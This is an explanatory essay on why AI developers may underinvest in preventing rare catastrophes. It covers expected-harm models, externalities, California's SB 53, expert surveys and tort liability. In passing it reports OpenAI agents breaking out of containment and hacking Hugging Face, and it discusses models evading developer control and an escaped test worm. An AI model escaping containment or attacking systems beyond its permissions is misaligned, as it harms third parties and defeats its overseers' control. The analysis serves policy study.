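# Why AI developers may spend too little on preventing rare catastrophes, and whether markets already price the risk

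## How a developer decides what to spend on preventing failures

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large AI models and spend money on making them less likely to do harm. They test models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and sometimes hold back a launch. They largely decide for themselves how much of this to do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary. It also found no established way to check, before a release, whether the risk a developer has accepted is reasonable.

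Economists have long studied how a railway or a chemical plant weighs the cost of precautions against what an accident would cost it, and when that calculation gives the same answer for the company as for society. For the failures that AI systems produce every day, there is decent reason to think the two answers are fairly close. The dispute is over failures that have rarely or never happened and that would do enormous harm. Some economists, lawyers and AI researchers expect profit-seeking developers to spend too little on preventing those. Others reply that lawsuits, contracts, insurance and reputation already make developers pay for the risk.

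### Everyday failures and catastrophic ones

Chatbots often fail in small ways, such as giving a wrong answer, insulting a user or going down for an afternoon. The harm is usually modest, and most of it falls on customers, who notice and can take their money elsewhere. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how that pressure reaches a developer. In the model, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customer questions. If the chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The model assumes that the provider's own reputation does not suffer and that nobody can sue it. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because agencies value a safer model more and the provider gets part of that extra value when it negotiates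 the access fee.

The provider collects only part of the benefit, though, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. So even for small errors, the market does not produce the ideal amount of spending, although it does push companies to spend on safety without a regulator requiring it. Tsoy restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors, the sort that decline along a known curve as a company adds safety training data, and expressly excludes catastrophic risks. That exclusion matters because nobody has a comparable curve for a disaster that has not yet occurred.

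Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts accidents by their size and frequency and by whether the victim is a customer. Small, frequent accidents include a user being mildly harmed by following a model's bad advice. Large accidents are rare and sudden and cost more than $100 million, such as when an AI coding agent introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, concludes that market forces discipline companies best where accidents are small or the victims are customers, and worst where accidents are large and the victims are not customers.

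California's legislators had to draw a line of their own. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually shortened to SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk has two parts. One concerns the size of the harm: a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage to property. The other concerns what the model is doing at the time, and there are three possibilities:

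- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the harm. The legislators excluded lawful activity of the federal government and information that a model repeats from public sources.

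The size threshold in California's SB 53 is a sensible guide elsewhere too. A catastrophic failure is a single AI-caused event that does very large harm, such as dozens of deaths or more than a billion dollars of damage. But the law's list of covered conduct is narrower than the economic problem. Trout's faulty coding agent could cost the world several billion dollars and still fall outside SB 53, because an ordinary bug is not a weapon, an attack or an escape.

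California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but three of the four kinds of incident in the statute involve death, injury or catastrophic harm that has already happened. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said this did not meet the reporting threshold. Near misses are much of the evidence anyone has about catastrophic risk, so excluding this one is a weakness in the rule.

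SB 53 lets developers choose how much to spend on preventing failures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach, which New York and Illinois have since imitated. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check what the companies claim.

### Care, expected harm and underinvestment

Care is the money and time a developer spends to make a failure less likely or less harmful. Some of it shows up in a budget, such as testing, data curation and safety research. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper from OpenAI, point out that much of it does not. A company also takes care when it ships later than it could have, turns down a lucrative product, or limits what a product can do (their example is a self-driving car with a lower top speed).

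Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A 10% chance of having to pay $100,000 has an expected cost of $10,000, which is the average payment if the same risk were taken many times. Losses from a disaster that can happen at most once never average out, so its expected harm is better understood as a way to compare choices. Expected harm also explains why people worry about tail risk, a very unlikely outcome whose harm is so large that it still matters to the average.

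In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) takes the social goal to be minimizing the sum of care costs and expected harm. He gives the example of an accident that would do harm of 100. With no care, the accident has a 15% chance of happening, so the total cost is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best because moving to high care costs 3 more but reduces expected harm by only 2. By this standard, a company that leaves some risk has not necessarily spent too little.

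Underinvestment means spending less on care than would minimise the combined cost of care and expected harm. In Shavell's example, society's total cost is 15 if a company takes no care, when it could have been 13. Shavell expects a company that never has to pay for the harm it does to take no care, since it would gain nothing from the expense.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives the general model. Let x be spending on care, h the harm from an accident, and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, but by less and less. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has this same sum as its own expected costs, so self-interest leads it to choose that level. A company that pays for only part of the harm spends too little on care. This underinvestment is a market failure, meaning that people and firms,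 each responding to the costs they personally face, end up with a worse result for society than one they could have reached.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the arguments about AI easier to compare. A developer spends x billion dollars a year on preventing failures. A disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, about a third of what the United States produces in a year, and the chance of one each year is 1%/(1 + x). That chance is 1% if the developer spends nothing, 0.5% if it spends $1 billion, and 0.2% if it spends $4 billion.

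Let L be the loss, in billions of dollars, that the developer expects to bear itself if the disaster happens. L includes damages, lost customers and anything else that reaches the company's own accounts. Its expected cost for the year is then

x + 0.01L/(1 + x)

and a developer that cares only about money makes this as small as possible. One more unit of care costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by 0.01L/(1 + x)². The developer stops where those are equal, at (1 + x)² = 0.01L, which gives

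x = √(0.01L) − 1.

If the developer bears the full harm, L is 10,000 and it spends $9 billion a year, which lowers the risk to 0.1%. It stops there because the ninth billion prevents about $1.1 billion of expected harm, while a tenth would prevent only about $0.9 billion. Society's total cost is $9 billion of care plus $10 billion of remaining expected harm, or $19 billion. The total would be $100 billion if the developer spent nothing on care, and the same if it spent $99 billion a year to lower the risk to 0.01%, so on this measure extreme caution can be as wasteful as none.

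The table shows the result for developers that expect to bear less than the full harm. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the last two columns count all harm, whoever pays for it.

| Loss the developer expects to bear (L) | Yearly spending on care | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 10 | 19 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.2% | 20 | 24 |
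| 400 | 1 | 0.5% | 50 | 51 |
| 100 or less | 0 | 1% | 100 | 100 |

The amounts in the table have no value as estimates, because nobody knows the real probability, the harm, or how quickly spending reduces the risk. Only the direction of change applies outside the example. As long as more care means less risk, a self-interested developer that expects to bear a smaller loss will spend less on care, or at best the same. The example also leaves out the option of not building the system, which some risks might justify.

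The formula also assumes that money is the only motive. Askell and her co-authors make the same assumption for much of their analysis, though they say they do not find it plausible, because companies are run by people, many of whom care about what their products do. They treat the profit-only company as a kind of worst case. That seems the right way to read the formula as well, although pressure from investors and competitors may weaken a company's good intentions.

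Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to estimate realistically how much society should spend. At the value Jones places on a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. If that risk were spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be worthwhile, depending on how well the spending worked. In most scenarios in Jones's fuller model, at least 1% of GDP a year is worth spending, even for a society that gives no weight to future generations. For the United States, 1% is roughly $300 billion, far above the $9 billion in the example. The two figures don't conflict, because Jones considers a threat to human survival and counts what a whole society should spend, whoever pays.

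### Why the private sum may come out too low

Two quantities besides L can distort the developer's spending in the example. P is the yearly chance of disaster that the developer believes it would face with no care at all, and c is what a dollar of care costs the developer, including lost time. The solution becomes x = √(PL/c) − 1. With the true P of 1%, the full L of 10,000 and c equal to 1, the developer spends $9 billion, as before. If L falls to a quarter of that, spending drops to $4 billion. Spending drops by the same amount if the developer bears the full loss but believes the risk is a quarter of its true size, or if delay makes each dollar of precaution cost it four.

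Four arguments for underinvestment correspond to these quantities. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the product, and a company can lose no more than it owns, so L may be far below the full harm. People tend to underrate disasters that have never happened, so P may be too low. Rivals can take the market while a careful company is still testing, so c may be too high. Optimists answer that other institutions already correct for this, since victims can sue, business customers can write responsibility for losses into their contracts, insurers can charge more for riskier systems, and customers are likely to leave a developer that causes a disaster. Their argument does not require these corrections to be perfect. In the example, a developer that bears only a quarter of the harm leaves society $5 billion a year worse off than the best possible outcome, while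 one that bears a hundredth leaves it $81 billion a year worse off. Much of the disagreement is about whether the share of harm that real developers bear is closer to a quarter or a hundredth.

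## Harm that falls on people who are not customers

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent move money between accounts, and the agent has a 1% chance each year of making a mistake that costs the bank $100 million. A bank that knows this treats the agent as costing $1 million a year on top of its price. If the developer halves the chance of the mistake, the agent is worth $500,000 a year more to the bank, and the developer can raise its price by up to that amount. A developer with a hundred such banks as customers could earn up to $50 million a year more from the same fix. If it doesn't fix the problem, a rival with a safer agent can win the banks over. The developer therefore pays for its customers' losses through lower prices or lost sales, even if no court orders it to.

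In 1973 the economist Walter Oi argued that buyers of consumer goods compare full prices, meaning the price in the shop plus the losses they expect from accidents. A manufacturer loses money by saving a dollar on safety if that adds two dollars to its customers' expected losses, because they will then pay two dollars less for the product. Askell and colleagues, who cite Oi, add that this depends on buyers and manufacturers both having accurate information about how dangerous the product is. Buyers of AI mostly lack that information. Consumers cannot judge the safety of aviation software for themselves, and a large neural network will be no easier to judge.

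The price signal is weak for harm to customers and missing for harm to anyone else. If the agent's flaw instead let thieves empty accounts at other banks, the bank using the agent would lose nothing and would have no reason to pay more for a version without the flaw. The other banks would pay for the fix, but they are third parties, who neither bought the system nor agreed to use it. Their loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide whether to cause it. The developer bears none of this loss unless courts make it compensate the other banks or its share price falls when it harms third parties.

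Third parties do get some protection, without paying for it, from safety measures that customers want for themselves. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, and Askell and colleagues use the case to point out that bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the people in the car. A lot of AI safety work has a similar effect, since a model that reliably follows instructions is worth more to the business that bought it and is also less likely to damage other people's property.

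Misuse is different because the buyer is the source of the danger. Someone who wants help attacking a power grid would pay extra for a model without safeguards, while an honest customer gains little from them and finds them a nuisance when the model refuses a harmless request. Microsoft made a related point about facial recognition, which buyers could use to invade people's privacy or suppress political speech, and called for regulation that would require companies to invest in safeguards. Without regulation or liability, safeguards against misuse may cost a company more than they bring in.

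### Why strangers cannot strike a deal

Ronald Coase's 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost" argued that people can sometimes fix an externality by bargaining. Say a rancher's cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops, and a fence would cost less than the damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the rancher builds the fence. If it does not, the farmer pays the rancher to build one. The fence goes up either way, provided the two can negotiate at little cost.

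In the worked example, with its $10 trillion disaster, people would gain by paying for more care. If a developer spends $1 billion a year on care when $9 billion would be best for society, the extra $8 billion would cost each person alive about one dollar a year. It would lower expected harm by $40 billion a year, or about five dollars each.

Nobody can arrange for the potential victims to pay a developer to make its model safer. The people who would die in some future pandemic do not know who they are, so none of them has a stronger reason than anyone else to start collecting the money, and some have not been born. Each of eight billion people does best by keeping their money and letting the others pay, since a safer model also protects those who contributed nothing. The developer would also have to prove that it had spent the money on care and would not have done so anyway. Coase recognised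 that the cost of bargaining can rule out a deal when many people are involved, and in such cases a government can act for the group.

The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk bear the costs that would otherwise fall on others, which economists call internalising the risk. One way is a tax equal to the damage. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks a tax suits carbon dioxide much better than AI. Economists can estimate roughly how much a tonne of emissions adds to the climate problem, but it is far harder to estimate how much risk a particular decision at an AI company adds.

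### Which catastrophes hurt customers

When the bank's agent loses the bank's own money, nearly all the harm falls first on the bank, which is the developer's customer. But after a catastrophic loss of several billion dollars, the bank may cut its lending or fail, and depositors, creditors and other banks then bear part of the loss.

In an AI-aided cyberattack, the AI developer's customer may well be the attacker. The victims might be a hospital, a water company, or thousands of small firms that run the same software, and if any of them also subscribed to the model, it would be a coincidence.

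Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in early 2026, roughly a twelfth of humanity, so if an AI-aided pathogen caused a pandemic that struck at random, it would kill many customers. But cancelling a subscription would not make anyone less likely to catch the disease, so the risk does not lower what customers will pay for a chatbot. Oi's buyers discount a product by the losses they would avoid by not buying it, and here they would avoid none. Counting customers among the dead therefore greatly overstates how much of the harm reaches the developer through its prices.

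A single government could not represent all the victims of a pandemic either. By Jones's figures, Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States and more than 7 million worldwide, so more than four in five of the deaths were in other countries.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch leads to misaligned incentives. This only partly supports the externality argument, because users are often customers and the developer bears some of their losses.

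For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the same experts gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. The study's examples of catastrophic outcomes include more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses, a higher threshold than California's. The percentages are averages of opinion, and Saeri and colleagues caution that they are not calibrated forecasts.

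Suppose that customers, as customers, would bear 4% of the $10 trillion disaster, and that their losses reach the developer in full and nothing else does. L is then $400 billion, the third case in the earlier table, so the developer spends $1 billion a year and leaves a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster. A second billion would lower that chance to 0.33% and prevent about $17 billion of expected harm. Only 4% of that benefit, about $670 million, would reach the developer through its customers, so it would lose money on the extra spending. People who are not customers still bear $48 billion of expected harm a year.

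Spending on care falls less steeply than the customers' share of the harm. In the example, customers bear one twenty-fifth of the harm, and the developer spends one ninth of the best amount on care. The first dollars of care prevent so much harm that the developer spends something unless the customers' share is 1% or less.

### What the safety reports say

In the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio 2025), 96 experts compared many potential AI harms to those of pollution and tobacco, where society may bear costs that the producer does not. They added that companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm that occurs long after the decision that led to it, and that uncertainty about the harm makes it hard to judge how much they should spend. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to prevent harm when it is spread thinly, comes late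 or is hard to trace. Their example is AI tools that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the tool.

This argument is mostly theoretical. The 2025 edition acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that it was reasoning from economic principles and other industries. It also allowed that a company planning for the long term might invest more than short-term pressure suggests, to keep its users' trust.

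Later work does not settle the matter. Tsoy's 2026 model leaves out catastrophes. Others have modelled how a regulator should divide a laboratory's computing power between safety and other uses, not how laboratories actually divide it. No one appears to have tested directly whether developers spend less on precautions as more of the potential harm falls on people who are not their customers. Such a test would be hard to run while developers publish so little about their spending.

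Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, filed ahead of its stock-market listing, shows which harms a developer counts when it writes for its owners. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) reports that the risk section takes up about 30% of the filing and covers catastrophic risk, job losses and rogue agents, each as a possible cost to Anthropic. The section does not count the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else, so it is close to a list of what goes into L. This does not prove indifference, since a prospectus is meant to tell investors what could go wrong for them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its charter commits it to balance shareholders' interests with the public's.

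### Safety research that helps competitors

Developers also miss out on much of the benefit of their safety discoveries. If one company finds a better way to detect deception in a model, others can copy the method, and people everywhere are a little safer. Weil calls this a public goods problem and suggests prizes, subsidies and government research as remedies. Trout says companies have already refined the familiar methods of training models to behave, which are central to today's products, but more exploratory work costs a lot up front and its benefits spill over to others. Trout therefore strongly suspects that the market undersupplies exploratory work, but admits that nobody knows how much of it will be necessary.

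Even if a developer had to pay for every death its own models caused, it would still have no financial reason to care about the deaths from other companies' models that its research could prevent.

### How much society should spend

Jones estimates how much would be worth spending if someone counted everybody's losses. The model has one representative person, who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of human extinction ten years from now. With no spending the risk is 1%, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and further spending has diminishing returns. Jones values the person's remaining life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

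A rule of thumb comes out of the model:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income to spend, δ is the risk, V is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, which give 1.8%. Solving the full model with the baseline assumptions gives 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption is different.

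| Change to the baseline | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then drew the uncertain assumptions at random ten million times, with the starting risk anywhere from zero to 2%. On average, the right amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP, or about $2.4 trillion a year for the United States. Spending at least 1% of GDP was worthwhile in 65% of the draws, but in a third the right amount was nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The main weakness of the estimate is that it depends heavily on how far a dollar lowers the risk of extinction, which nobody has measured. Jones concludes that the actions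 of AI companies have huge externalities and that the market left alone is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a still higher figure by instead calculating what society would give up every year, for ever, to eliminate the danger. They find it would give up at least 10% of consumption, even at the low odds they attribute to Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for doubting such risks. They call the present underinvestment "colossal". But the 10% is what society would be willing to pay for complete safety, and spending that much might not achieve it. They compare that figure with an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, which is a share of papers, not of spending.

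### How much developers do spend

Figures for actual spending are scarce and poor. The most useful is Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that the estimate covers a single week of 2026 and relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was $5.56 billion in the second quarter of that year, and 6% of that is about $330 million, or $1.3 billion a year. This overstates spending on computing for safety research, because part of the bill pays for serving customers. It still understates the total cost of Anthropic's precautions, which also includes salaries and the cost of holding back releases, as Anthropic says it has done.

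If ten companies each spent $1.3 billion, the total would be $13 billion, or about 0.04% of American GDP. Even if the true figure were ten times as large, it would be less than half of the 1% that Jones finds worthwhile in most cases. Jones's figure is for society as a whole, so developers are not responsible for the entire gap. But the gap is so wide that counting the spending more accurately is unlikely to close it.

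The word "safety" is a source of error because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable. Anthropic says that it assesses its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it may have no better internal figure to publish. Counting publications is not an adequate substitute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to judge from titles alone whether each company's publications were about safety. It warns readers to discount the differences between companies, since Google DeepMind's list is an index of papers while OpenAI's and Anthropic's are blog posts picked for their websites.

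Promises about safety spending are easier to find than records of actual spending. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. In 2024, a group of prominent researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Six AI and chip companies made commitments in a White House accord in September 2026, but Gan points out that the text set no amount of computing for safety research.

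### Developers would suffer too

One objection is that a catastrophe would harm developers too. An AI system that killed everybody would kill the company's founders, staff and investors along with their children, and a lesser disaster could still ruin them. This objection has some merit. The representative person in Jones's model is entirely selfish and still wants to spend heavily on safety, so a founder who believes they have a 1% chance of being killed should want to as well.

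The reply covers only a narrow range of outcomes, though. A pandemic that killed a million people would kill about one person in 8,000, and the people who run an AI company would almost certainly survive it. They would share everyone else's fate only in an extinction, and most events that count as catastrophic failures fall far short of that. Forecasters in an earlier tournament, whose result Saeri and colleagues cite, put the chance of AI causing extinction this century at roughly 3%.

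Even when the risk is extinction, developers acting in their own interest ignore the harm to nearly everyone else. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $1 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. At $10 million a life, it is worth $100 to each person it protects, or $34 billion to the 340 million people in the United States alone. The developer's staff and main shareholders, say 10,000 people, together gain only $1 million. Even if they valued their own lives at $1 billion each, the precaution would be worth $100 million to them, a tenth of its cost. Fear of dying can stop developers from taking a gamble they expect to go badly, but it gives them little reason to pay for expensive reductions in small risks, and most precautions against rare disasters are of that kind.

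Jones's selfish person behaves differently because that person represents the whole population, and so bears the same share of the cost of caution as of the harm. A developer's insiders pay most of the cost of caution but get only a tiny share of the protection, and they collect a disproportionate share of the gains from going ahead. A founder with a $10 billion stake who expects a delay to cut its value by a tenth stands to lose $1 billion by waiting. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth that much only to someone who values their own life at $100 billion or more.

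Broad ownership reduces this problem a little. Pension funds that hold shares in a developer also hold shares in other companies that a disaster would damage, so the developer's owners, taken together, bear more of the harm than its founders do. But losses in a portfolio reflect lost profits, not lost lives, and small shareholders have almost no say over when a model is released.

People alive today may also be willing to take risks that later generations would not choose for them. Jones recalls earlier work showing that fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates. People already living would get the extra years, but extinction would deprive people not yet born, who are neither customers nor shareholders, of their whole lives.

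## What courts can make developers pay

People who lose money or a relative because of an AI system can't take their business elsewhere if they were never customers, but they can sue. If a court makes the developer pay for the whole loss, even a company that cares only about money has reason to spend the right amount on precautions. The government doesn't have to work out that amount, because the developer will do so and knows more about its system than any official does.

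### The case for relying on lawsuits

In 2026 this argument came mainly from people close to the Trump administration. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in September that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports his complaint that the companies wanted to hand over their liability while people inside them were warning of a 10% chance of extinction. Bessent also blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face breach and said the labs "can slow down any time they want to."

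When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed slowing down, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, told them to go ahead and do so, arguing that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to a government approval process because it would supersede product liability.

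That worry has some basis, since a developer with an official licence for its model can tell a jury that it did what the law required. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US courts normally treat compliance with regulations only as evidence of reasonable care. Compliance is a complete defence only if a legislature makes it one. Congress could therefore require approval without changing the right to sue.

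The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, makes a similar case in *A guide to crafting a liability regime*. The firm describes liability law as general-purpose, flexible and already adapting to AI, and says audits and impact assessments take money and time that small companies lack.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wants developers to be liable too. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he complains that people on the libertarian right use liability as an argument against regulation, which he says does not follow. He quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who pointed out that somebody still has to pass new laws for AI or work out how the old ones apply to it. Sacks may also be more relaxed than others about leaving matters to the courts because he thinks the danger is smaller. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to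 ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him as saying that the fear of AI is "becoming a panic".

### What developers have paid so far

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) that the settlement received final approval in July. The total is less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in an average month of the second quarter of 2026.

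The authors had advantages that victims of an AI accident would lack. Copyright law sets minimum damages for each work, so they did not have to prove how much the piracy had cost them, and a list of the downloaded books identified them. Anthropic had also taken the books on purpose. The settlement is good evidence that courts can make an AI company pay a large sum, but weak evidence about how they would treat an accident.

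Suits over deaths are more relevant to catastrophes. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen suits against OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and a "dangerous public nuisance". In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company that later filed for bankruptcy, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. Users and their families tend to bring these suits, but the rulings will affect later suits by people who did not use the product.

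The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence against its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so the main threat is an order that restricts what the company does, with fines if it disobeys. More than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach.

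None of these amounts is close to the cost of a catastrophe. The developer in the worked example spent nothing on care when it expected a loss of $100 billion or less, and no judgment so far would lead a developer to expect a loss even that large.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most of these claims fall under tort law, which lets people sue for injuries whether or not they had a contract with whoever caused them. Each US state has its own version, built up largely by judges case by case. The default rule is negligence, under which defendants are liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, that this failure caused the injury, and that the law allows damages for that kind of injury.

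A company owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk of injury or property damage, so van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that developers already have considerable exposure to liability. In a hypothetical case they wrote in 2024, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines, and the victims sue the company for poor containment. Bessent had a respectable legal theory for blaming the managers when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026.

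It is harder to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts rely heavily on industry standards, so a developer risks liability if it skips a test all its rivals run, but is fairly safe if it follows common practice. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a developer that trains and tests its model in all the standard ways, after which someone bypasses the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge scam. The developer would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail. Weil compares this with a road accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car.

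In the worked example, a developer that spends the ideal $9 billion a year has taken reasonable care, so a court applying negligence correctly would order it to pay nothing if the disaster happened anyway. The developer's yearly cost is $9 billion, while society's is $19 billion. If the system were worth $15 billion a year, the developer would build it, although society would be better off without it. Under strict liability, meaning liability whether or not the developer took reasonable care, it would face the full $19 billion and would not build the system. Negligence gives even this result only if the court sets the standard at $9 billion. If every developer spends $1 billion, a jury may well accept that as reasonable.

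Negligence liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems, because plaintiffs can use a written record of a risk against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could reduce this effect by requiring companies to investigate and document risks, or by treating such records as evidence of care.

Product liability is a set of special rules for people who make and sell things. Plaintiffs usually claim that the design was defective or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. The rules, which lawyers often call strict, mix stricter tests with ones close to negligence, and the mix varies by state. They apply only to products, and by 2024 the few courts that had considered software had usually held that it counts as a product only when it is part of a physical object. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case took a different view of the app's design, and other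 courts may do the same.

Full strict liability applies to activities that courts consider abnormally dangerous. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger pays for the injuries that result, however careful they were. Weil wants courts to treat the creation of powerful AI systems the same way. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts look at how great the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. They rarely add new activities to this category. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to add AI if they see it as socially useful.

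Courts also tend not to apply the rule to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. A developer may therefore lose its best defence if its agents escape during its own tests, because it has not sold them. Victims would have a harder case against the developer if a customer used a purchased model to attack a bank.

### Where a claim over a catastrophe can fail

If a terrorist uses a model to help make a pathogen, the developer will say that the terrorist, not the company, caused the deaths. Courts usually accept that defence when the misuse was unforeseeable, but developers would struggle to convince a jury that it was after the industry's public warnings. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

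A suit may not reach trial even if the harm was foreseeable. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. In 2005 Congress passed a law that protects those manufacturers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about liability for AI misuse, as they have about guns.

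Victims must also trace the harm to its source. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the criminal used AI, let alone whose. Several companies may have been involved in the system, including those that trained the model, adapted it and ran it. A victim who can't show what went wrong inside the system may still win, since a court can infer fault from the event itself. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light.

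Courts rarely award damages for many kinds of loss. If a faulty AI coding agent shut down payment systems for a week, most of the harm would be lost business, and US courts generally reject negligence claims for lost income from people who suffered no injury or property damage. Judges have also sometimes limited liability because the total would be enormous or impossible to calculate. It is even harder to hold a company liable for contributing indirectly to a disaster. In Weil's example, a company publishes a model that helps competitors catch up, which pushes a leading developer into a careless release. Nobody could sue the company that published the model, although it had raised the risk.

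Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and a catastrophe well short of that could leave a country without working courts. If a catastrophe killed a million people, the courts might still work, but the damages would exceed what the developer owns, so it would pay nothing more for any harm beyond that point.

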